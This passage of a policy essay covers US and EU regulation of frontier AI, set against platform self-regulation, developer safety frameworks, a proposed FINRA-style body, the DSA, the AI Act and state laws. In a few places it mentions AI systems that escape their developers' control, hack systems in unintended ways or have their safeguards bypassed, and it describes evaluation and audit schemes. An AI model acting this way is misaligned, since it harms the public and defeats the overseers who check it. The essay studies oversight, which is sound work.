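The draft also had little to do with the usual argument for a national market. It would have displaced laws about developing models, which affect a few rich companies and are so far similar to one another. A small business selling software in many states has to worry about laws on using and deploying AI, and the draft left those alone. It would therefore have done little to address Thierer's concern for small application providers.

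In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors tried to displace state law only where the bill set federal rules. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that states could impose no new duties on developers on the three subjects the bill covered, but could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. The federal rules were still a ceiling on those three subjects, so a state that later decided a federal deadline for reporting accidents was too slow could not have set a faster one.

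Trahan's November floor solves that problem but raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose the federal law gave developers fifteen days to report a wide range of incidents, and a state required a report within a day but only if someone had stolen a model. A developer that disliked the state law could argue in court that it was less protective overall because it covered fewer incidents.

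### Expiry dates and reviews

If nobody can predict what rules AI will need, lawmakers can at least set a date to reconsider the ones they pass. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires a study of the law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the study finds.

Congress most often does nothing, so a sunset clause matters mainly for which rules remain if Congress doesn't act. Under the June draft, pre-emption would have ended after three years, while the summary gave no such limit for the developers' duties. Inaction would then have restored the states' powers and left the federal rules in place. If the duties had expired and pre-emption had stayed, there would have been a regulatory gap like the one under the 2025 moratorium.

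Congress has tried a three-year sunset on pre-emption before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act's ban on state and local taxes on internet access was due to expire in October 2001. Congress renewed it repeatedly, sometimes after letting it lapse, and made it permanent in 2016. Internet companies and their customers had become used to the exemption, and few members wanted to be responsible for a new tax on going online. One benefit was that Congress used the renewals to update its definition of internet access as the technology changed.

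This history suggests that a temporary ban on state AI laws might not stay temporary. But a ban on safety rules may not be as popular as a ban on taxes, and critics of AI companies would have more objections to raise at each renewal than state tax collectors did. Even a three-year ban would be long given how quickly AI changes. At the end of 2023, chatbots could write short programs but could not reliably work alone for hours. A state that lost its power to legislate then could not have passed laws in response to later developments.

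Sunsets also leave companies unable to plan around a rule that may expire. Critics of the Graham and Durbin plan for Section 230 made this objection, according to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen. If Congress missed the deadline, small platforms would lose their protection with nothing to replace it, while the largest could withstand the wait.

Short expiry dates seem to suit emergency powers best. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew the final order only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. The bill would have made this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so they could not have used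 export controls instead.

Reviews avoid sudden gaps but are easy to ignore. The 1998 tax law created a commission to study the question and advise Congress. Its members reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority they needed for formal recommendations, and Congress extended the ban. A review has more effect if the reviewer can change the rule. The July bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and let an official raise that number. The summary mentions no power to lower it, so Congress would probably have to pass another law to cover equally dangerous models if developers learned to train them with less computing.

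## Self-regulation by platforms and by AI companies

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, so apart from a few state laws, developers follow safety rules they wrote themselves. In 1997, the Clinton administration similarly hoped internet companies would largely regulate themselves.

People use "self-regulation" for at least three arrangements, which differ in who can check a company and what happens if it fails:

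- Voluntary promises. A company announces what it will do, judges for itself whether it has done it, and can change its mind.
- Industry codes with outside monitoring. Several companies sign the same text, and a public body or independent group reports on how well they keep to it, but cannot punish them.
- A supervised self-regulatory body. The law makes companies join a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members, while a public agency approves the rules and can overrule it.

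Platforms have mostly tried promises and codes.

### The EU's disinformation code

In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Their promises included cutting off advertising money from sites that spread falsehoods, labelling political advertisements and closing fake accounts. The European Commission had asked for the code and monitored it, but could not fine anyone for breaking it. A panel of media companies, fact-checkers, campaigners and academics reviewed the draft and complained that it had no measurable objectives and was "by no means self-regulation".

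The panel was right about measurement. In September 2020 the Commission found that companies had applied the code unevenly and had not supplied the data outsiders needed to judge the results. A company could report how many fake accounts it had closed, for instance, but nobody outside the company could tell how many remained.

The signatories agreed a much more detailed version of the code in June 2022. The following February the Commission criticised Twitter, which Elon Musk had recently bought, for submitting a report with too little data. Twitter left the code in May 2023 and faced no penalty. That September TrustLab, a company that measures online content, published a comparison of six platforms in Slovakia, Poland and Spain. Twitter, by then renamed X, had the highest share of disinformation.

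A code that companies can leave without consequences is likely to lose the members that most need it. The Commission could tolerate X's departure because the Digital Services Act was about to impose legal duties on the largest platforms, whether or not they had signed a code.

### What transparency reports left out

Most large platforms also publish figures about themselves. In 2010, Google began reporting governments' demands to remove content or hand over user data. Those reports have been useful, probably because Google gained from exposing that pressure.

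Companies have less reason to be candid about their own failures. In 2021 Facebook reported that about 97% of the hate speech it removed had been found by its software before any user complained. That figure leaves out the hate speech Facebook didn't remove, so it can be high even when most hate speech stays up. Internal documents released that year by Frances Haugen, a former employee, show that Facebook estimated it acted on only 3% to 5% of the hate speech on its service. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, of which its software found 39, the published figure is 97.5% and 960 messages are still up.

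Meta later hired the accounting firm EY to check its figures. EY concluded in 2022 that Meta had calculated them fairly, but it checked only the figures Meta had chosen to publish. Facebook also chose when to publish. Early in 2021 it shelved a report on its most-viewed posts, in which the top link was a news story about a doctor who died after a Covid vaccination. It released the report that August, after the *New York Times* had obtained a copy.

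### CrowdTangle and the loss of data access

Journalists and researchers could use CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook bought in 2016, to see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were spreading fastest. In 2020 Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* used it to publish a daily list of the ten best-performing links on Facebook, and right-wing commentators dominated the list. Facebook executives objected that the list ranked links by reactions, comments and shares, not by how many people had seen them. This was a fair criticism, but only Facebook had the data on how many people had seen each post.

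Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped accepting new users in 2022 and closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. The replacement, Meta Content Library, includes view counts, which CrowdTangle lacked. But Meta limited access to academic and nonprofit researchers who apply, which excluded most newsrooms.

Other researchers lost access more abruptly. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of a New York University team that studied political advertisements using data that users volunteered. The company cited a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which replied that the settlement did not prevent such research. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023 and asked heavy users of the data for at least $42,000 a month.

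Data that a company shares voluntarily can also be misleading. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that a dataset Facebook had given to academics didn't match the company's own report on popular posts. Facebook had mistakenly left out about half of its American users, and several years of research had relied on the data.

Platforms did have a good reason to be careful about sharing data. An academic at Cambridge had passed data on tens of millions of Facebook users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019. But privacy concerns can't explain the shutdown of CrowdTangle, which covered only public posts.

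### Shared lists of child abuse images

Companies have cooperated much better against images of child sexual abuse. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a numerical fingerprint, called a hash, that stays nearly the same if somebody resizes the picture. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, and similar organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. A platform compares the hash of each upload with these lists, then removes and reports any match. Companies don't have to share the images themselves.

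American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse images when they find them, but doesn't require them to look. Many look anyway, and in 2023 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 36 million reports. There is a legal reason to keep the searches voluntary, because if the government required them, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and exclude evidence it gathered without a warrant.

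Conditions for cooperation are unusually good here because hardly anyone disputes what belongs on the list, possessing the images is a crime, and a platform that removes them doesn't lose customers it wants to keep. Even so, companies' efforts have varied widely. Meta's services sent about 30 million of the reports in 2023, while Apple sent 267. Apple had earlier dropped a plan to scan photos being uploaded to its cloud storage after objections about privacy.

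AI developers have some problems of this kind. If one discovers a new trick for getting past a model's safeguards, warning the others takes little effort and benefits all of them. Delaying a model's release is different, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Promises by AI companies

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-made content. Wheeler (2023), in *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, was optimistic and noted that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the commitments. Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with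 AI* objected that the testing would be less effective unless independent experts validated it.

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that had signed by then on what they had disclosed about keeping their promises. The companies averaged about half the available points overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights. The low figure is hard to interpret, since a company may guard its weights well without describing how.

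Developers have made more specific promises in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A framework typically works like this:

1. The company names capabilities that would be dangerous, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold for each and tests its models for signs that they are approaching it.
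3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before it goes further.

These documents have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons. But the company that wants to release the model also writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. And in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

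Anthropic had promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral pause commitments and promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a plan for its safety work. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. That November, critics cited the decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", 2026).

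Kaplan is right that if one company stops and a less careful one takes the lead, the pause may make nobody safer. Anthropic also announced the change openly, which is better than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it. But every developer can make the same argument, so a unilateral promise to pause is weakest when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when the public would most want the company to keep it. Kaplan's reasoning supports a rule that binds all developers.

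Legal pressure can also lead companies to promise less. Juries in New Mexico penalised Meta for misleading the public about its conduct, and a company's lawyers might conclude that it should say as little as possible.

### The government's voluntary arrangements

The Trump administration has added further agreements. In May 2026 it arranged to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June the president signed an order asking developers for early access to their models. He had postponed an earlier version, and the final one cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

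In August the leading companies accepted a framework for these reviews that the government did not plan to publish. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that even the framework's thresholds and the models it covers are secret. By contrast, researchers knew what the EU's disinformation code required, though they complained that they couldn't check compliance with it.

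AI executives signed a public accord with Trump on 29 September. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work to prevent their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". They also agreed to let "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The accord is "morally binding", according to the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. In practice, this means no court will enforce it.

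Tom Wheeler had lost his earlier optimism by then. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The audit clause supports his objection. An auditor who asks only whether a model does what its designers intended is in much the same position as EY, which checked Meta's figures but did not decide which figures Meta should publish.

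### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have since given outsiders internal access. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

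OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

These arrangements give assessors much more access than Meta offered researchers. CrowdTangle's users saw only public posts, whereas someone with an employee's access can notice things the company would never have put in a report. The agreed scope probably matters more than the redactions. An assessor who is allowed to study a model's behaviour, but not how managers decided to release it, could write an accurate report and still miss the most important failure.

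Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access is comparable, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish what it finds. No statute requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep embedded assessors, so either company could end the arrangement, much as Meta closed CrowdTangle. For now, the assessors' main protection is that ending it straight after a critical report would look bad.

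### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants an institution with more authority. In July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, predicted that AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities was probably only a few years away. He proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. As Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes it, the plan has four main parts:

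- The leading developers would pay for the body, but its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.
- The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for safety and security, together with government laboratories where national security is involved.
- Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, about 30 days before release.
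- Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something stronger, a federal agency like the one for aviation that could block releases from its first day.

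Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version of the proposed body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026, but in early December it was still a proposal.

### What FINRA depends on

FINRA is a nonprofit corporation funded by brokers. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that such a body works because membership is compulsory and a government agency can direct or veto what it does. The SEC can change or delete FINRA's rules, and brokers can appeal penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA also enforces Acts of Congress, so it doesn't have to invent its own standard of honest dealing. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA rests on nearly a century of securities law.

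Hassabis's body would begin without most of this. No federal statute defines an unsafe model, and no developer would have to join. In its voluntary phase, the body would be closer to the EU's disinformation code than to FINRA, and a developer that disliked its test results could leave, as Twitter left the code. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made the same point to Kahn's readers when he asked for a clear and precise plan for moving from the voluntary system to a compulsory one.

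The SEC's role also grew because brokers' self-regulation kept falling short. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". The Cato Institute recounts that Congress expanded the agency's powers in 1975 after experience had exposed gaps. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' margins wide. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police those dealers.

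Christie and Schultz found the pattern in ordinary price data that no dealer could withhold. Few outsiders have comparable data on frontier models.

FINRA now has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority.

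### Objections from both directions

Some critics think a FINRA for AI would be too weak. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made this case in "A FINRA for AI? Be Careful What You Wish For", published in October 2026. In a passage that Ramzanali and Lenhart quote, it sees "little evidence" that FINRA has adequately policed brokers, even with the SEC behind it. It warns that an AI body without an agency like the SEC behind it would be weaker still. Kahn gives examples of FINRA's leniency. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, though a consulting firm counted at least 13 that qualified. FINRA's former head of enforcement has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

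Wheeler questions whose interests the rules would serve, and his *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* stresses the need to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, which he wrote with Blair Levin for Brookings, calls for enforceable standards that apply to everyone. Without them, the two expect a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences. A supervised body with compulsory membership could provide such standards, so Wheeler's argument is stronger against the voluntary phase than against FINRA's full structure.

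Others object to any national regulator. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. On this view, FINRA's officials enforce federal law, so the Constitution requires the president or another authorised official to appoint them. No court has yet abolished FINRA on that ground.

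In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), however, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The Cato Institute argues that loose government supervision lets a private body exercise public power without accountability, while close supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. It proposes instead several specialised testing bodies, each under an existing agency, with the government keeping the power to block a model. Cato admits that companies might shop around for the easiest tester, so it would add a federal minimum standard.

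### The case for a supervised body

Thomas argues for a private regulator mainly on practical grounds. He puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much, but it has allowed private regulators of finance and the electricity grid to hire at market rates and write rules quickly. A private board may also be better protected from politics than an independent agency, since the president can now dismiss the heads of those agencies at will.

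Thomas also proposes safeguards against capture. Independent governors would outnumber those from industry. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so developers could not threaten to withhold its money. The supervising agency could set a deadline for a rule and write its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one. He also expects rivals to want one another inspected.

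A compulsory body would hold all companies that sell in America to the same standard. Among those companies, this would address the reason Kaplan gave for abandoning Anthropic's promise to pause. The body could also act before a release, which matters if the harm would be irreversible.

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, though, and can expel one without much effect on the market or on its own finances. A body for frontier AI would have only a handful of members, each so large that refusing its model could unsettle the stock market and prompt a call to the White House. Thomas's levy would protect the body's budget from that pressure, but not its willingness to refuse a model. He accepts that legislation is essential. A statute with compulsory membership, tests before release and an agency able to overrule the industry would set ex ante rules, regardless of who employed the inspectors.

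## Duties that frontier AI laws have taken from platform law

Congress has not passed the statute that a supervised regulator would need, but the European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. Many of the duties in those laws resemble the ones the EU placed on the largest platforms in 2022, and supporters often say they learned from social media to act sooner.

### What senators say they learned

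Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, chaired hearings on AI in 2023. That July he said Congress's mistake on social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger". His office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* lists what he wanted for AI: a new agency, licences for companies developing high-risk AI, outside testing and audits, limits on AI in elections and nuclear weapons, and data access for researchers. He welcomed the promises that seven companies had made to the White House a few days earlier but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

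European platform law already included audits and researcher access, but not licensing. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 had even barred governments from requiring online services to get permission before opening. By proposing licensing, Blumenthal therefore went beyond the rules he wished Congress had written for Facebook.

In 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote with Josh Hawley. According to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, the bill would ban companies from offering minors AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and would require companions to tell every user that they are not human. It would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly give minors chatbots that simulate sexual conduct or encourage suicide or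 violence. "I'm done with 'trust us'," Blumenthal told the committee. The bill still had to pass both houses.

The ban is much stricter than the children's privacy law of 1998, which lets a parent consent for a child under 13. Megan Garcia and other bereaved parents had asked Congress to act, and their cases show how grave the harm can be, though not how common it is or how many lonely teenagers benefit from an AI companion. The criminal penalties could have some of the effect that FOSTA had on Craigslist. To avoid prosecution, a company may keep minors off its ordinary chatbot too, which it can't do reliably without checking every adult's age.

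CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* predicted in 2023 that regulating content would destroy any consensus on AI. Democrats and Republicans had both supported the platforms until they disagreed about which posts should stay up. The American laws passed since 2023 are mostly consistent with this warning, since they deal with catastrophes or children and leave political speech alone. European legislators were less cautious, and their platform law covers both content and design.

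### How the Digital Services Act works

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) kept the conditional safe harbour of 2000 and added duties that increase with a service's size. For the largest services, the system works like this:

1. The European Commission designates any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company then has four months to comply.
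2. The company assesses the "systemic risks" that arise from its service's design or use. These include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights. It must do so at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, under the text reproduced in EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022).
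3. It adopts "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, such as changing the design of the service or its terms.
4. An independent auditor checks every year whether the company has complied, and the company publishes the result.
5. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request internal data to study systemic risks. Others can use data that is already public on the service.
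6. If the company breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A video site with 50 million European users that wanted to introduce autoplay for teenagers would first have to consider whether it would keep them awake at night and, if so, what to do about it. Nobody would have to prove that autoplay had made a particular child ill, as K.G.M. had to in Los Angeles, or persuade a judge that it counts as design rather than content.

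A legal duty to give researchers access to data replaces the voluntary access that Meta ended when it closed CrowdTangle. A company under this duty can no longer withdraw access when it dislikes the findings.

### Three fines in three and a half years

The European Commission made its first designations on 25 April 2023. By November 2026 it supervised 28 services and had opened formal proceedings over 12 of them, according to its list of enforcement actions. It had imposed three fines, worth €870 million in total.

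| Company | Case opened | Fine | What the company did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | Sold misleading "blue checkmarks", kept a poor archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | Failed to assess properly the risk of illegal products |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | Did too little about unsafe and counterfeit products |

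The cases took between 19 and 28 months. AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in product safety (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The Commission had found, among other things, that sellers could evade the company's checks by listing a product in the wrong category (datalawgy, *DSA tracker #10*).

The Commission has also got companies to change their services without fining them. In 2024 TikTok withdrew from Europe a feature that paid users to watch videos. In November 2026 Meta settled a case by agreeing to let people report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*).

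Two of the fines concern shopping and the third concerns transparency. None was for harm to teenagers or elections, the risks most prominent in the debate about platforms. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, but it had not made a final decision by November. The American states used much older consumer protection laws to obtain $17 billion from Meta in a single settlement. That is more than the largest fine the DSA allows, which would be about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue.

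A regulator that can order a redesign does not need to collect the most money. American juries also took about two decades to hold Meta liable, but the record does not suggest that ex ante rules work quickly.

Outsiders have also found it hard to judge the Commission's own work. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that the public first saw the decision against X because Republicans in the US House of Representatives released it. The Commission has since published its decisions on X and Temu, but generally keeps the evidence behind its cases confidential.

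### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, after OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly European users of its search function. OpenAI must comply with the Act's rules for such search engines from January 2027. The Act's drafters defined a search engine broadly enough to include a chatbot that searches the web, though they had not planned for chatbots.

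It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, because ChatGPT may answer a question about a rash or a debt without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the chat function might count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. They argue that even on a narrower reading, OpenAI has to assess how the underlying model selects and cites sources. OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of the advertisements it shows.

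This could benefit researchers. The group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, and researchers will be able to make similar requests to OpenAI.

### The AI Act's duties for the largest models

The DSA's heaviest duties depend on how many people use a service. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", a phrase regulators used for banks and later for platforms. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

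These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to National Law Review, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

| Duty | Digital Services Act | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
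|---|---|---|
| Telling the regulator | Publish user numbers every six months | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold |
| Assessing systemic risks | Every year and before critical new features | During development, release and use |
| Reducing those risks | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Every year | None in the Act |
| Access for outside researchers | Yes | None |
| Testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave | **No platform counterpart** | Yes |
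| Reporting serious incidents | **No general platform counterpart** | Yes, to the EU's AI Office |
| Protecting the model from theft | **No platform counterpart** | Yes |
| Largest fine | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

According to the AI Act's preamble, a company that builds a model into a designated platform and follows the Digital Services Act's risk rules should normally be treated as meeting the corresponding AI duties. ERTICO, a transport technology association, reports that a 2026 amendment gave the AI Office more power over AI that companies build into very large platforms.

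Some duties have no counterpart in platform law because AI models differ from websites. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas copying Facebook's software would not bring its users. Testing also matters more for AI because developers cannot predict everything a model will do. The text in Prighter's *Article 55* requires "adversarial testing", in which people try to make the model do something harmful.

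Leaving out audits and researcher access is harder to justify. European legislators borrowed the DSA's risk assessments but took much less from the provisions that let other people check them. Under Article 55, the Commission must keep the documents it receives confidential. That makes sense for a test showing how a model could help someone make a virus, since publishing it might help an attacker, but less sense for information about whether a company ran the tests it said it would. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act partly fills the gap by calling for outside evaluators in many cases.

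### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, and the state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027, although many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

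| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties? | Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million |
| What must they publish? | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Much the same |
| How soon must they report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
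| Must they hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes, every year |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties |

All three laws address catastrophes. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois counts an event as catastrophic when a model materially contributes to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither definition covers a chatbot that encourages one teenager to kill himself.

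The state laws draw on platform law less directly than European law does. The frameworks that developers must publish are based on ones that Anthropic and its rivals had already written voluntarily, and the states made ignoring them a civil violation. None of the three laws lets an official decide that a model is too dangerous to release. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not.

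A company with a weak framework can therefore still comply with the law. California's law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, though it does require developers to publish and justify a significant change to their framework within 30 days. The penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, while the maximum fine under the AI Act would be at least 3%. Frontier developers earn far more than $500 million, so bad publicity and later lawsuits will probably worry them more than the fine.

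The duty to report incidents has a better precedent in aviation. Airlines and aircraft makers send incident reports to an independent research organisation, which circulates them without naming the company. By contrast, CSIS points to a federal programme for sharing information on cyber threats, which many companies joined but few used to share anything useful. The states solve this problem by making reports compulsory. But the reports go to officials, who may use them to start an investigation, so developers have a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly. Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois should help, because employees can report incidents that managers would prefer not to count.

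The Illinois audit is the clearest parallel with the DSA. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups worried about liability and open-source developers. The auditor checks compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, not whether that framework is strict enough. An audit can still reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised because it was under pressure to release.

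Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers told Dougherty (2026) that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The description is fair for disclosure, because a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for Illinois. California also plans, under SB 813, to designate independent organisations that verify AI risks.

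### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act also began mainly as a disclosure law. The July 2026 version would have placed heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals before it. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in what a developer must do before the regulator objects:

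- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, and it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

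Schiff's bill comes closest to the licences that Blumenthal wanted in 2023. It has no precedent in platform law, since the DSA lets a company launch a risky feature once it has assessed and addressed the risk. The rules for medicines and aircraft are better precedents. Such a rule can prevent irreversible harm, but any delay at the regulator would also hold back useful models. The SAFE AI Act would legally require the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic, and the evaluators would answer to an agency with power over the company.

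### Users, computing power and danger

Legislators who borrowed duties from the DSA could not use its threshold of 45 million users. The number of users is a reasonable measure of how much harm a social network can do, because the harm is spread across the people who use it. But a model that helps someone build a weapon can do serious harm with only one user, and a company might offer such a model to a few hundred laboratories without coming close to the threshold.

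Computing power has been the usual substitute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so the rule can apply before release, and hardly any small company can afford enough to reach the threshold. But computing power measures the resources used to train a model rather than the result.

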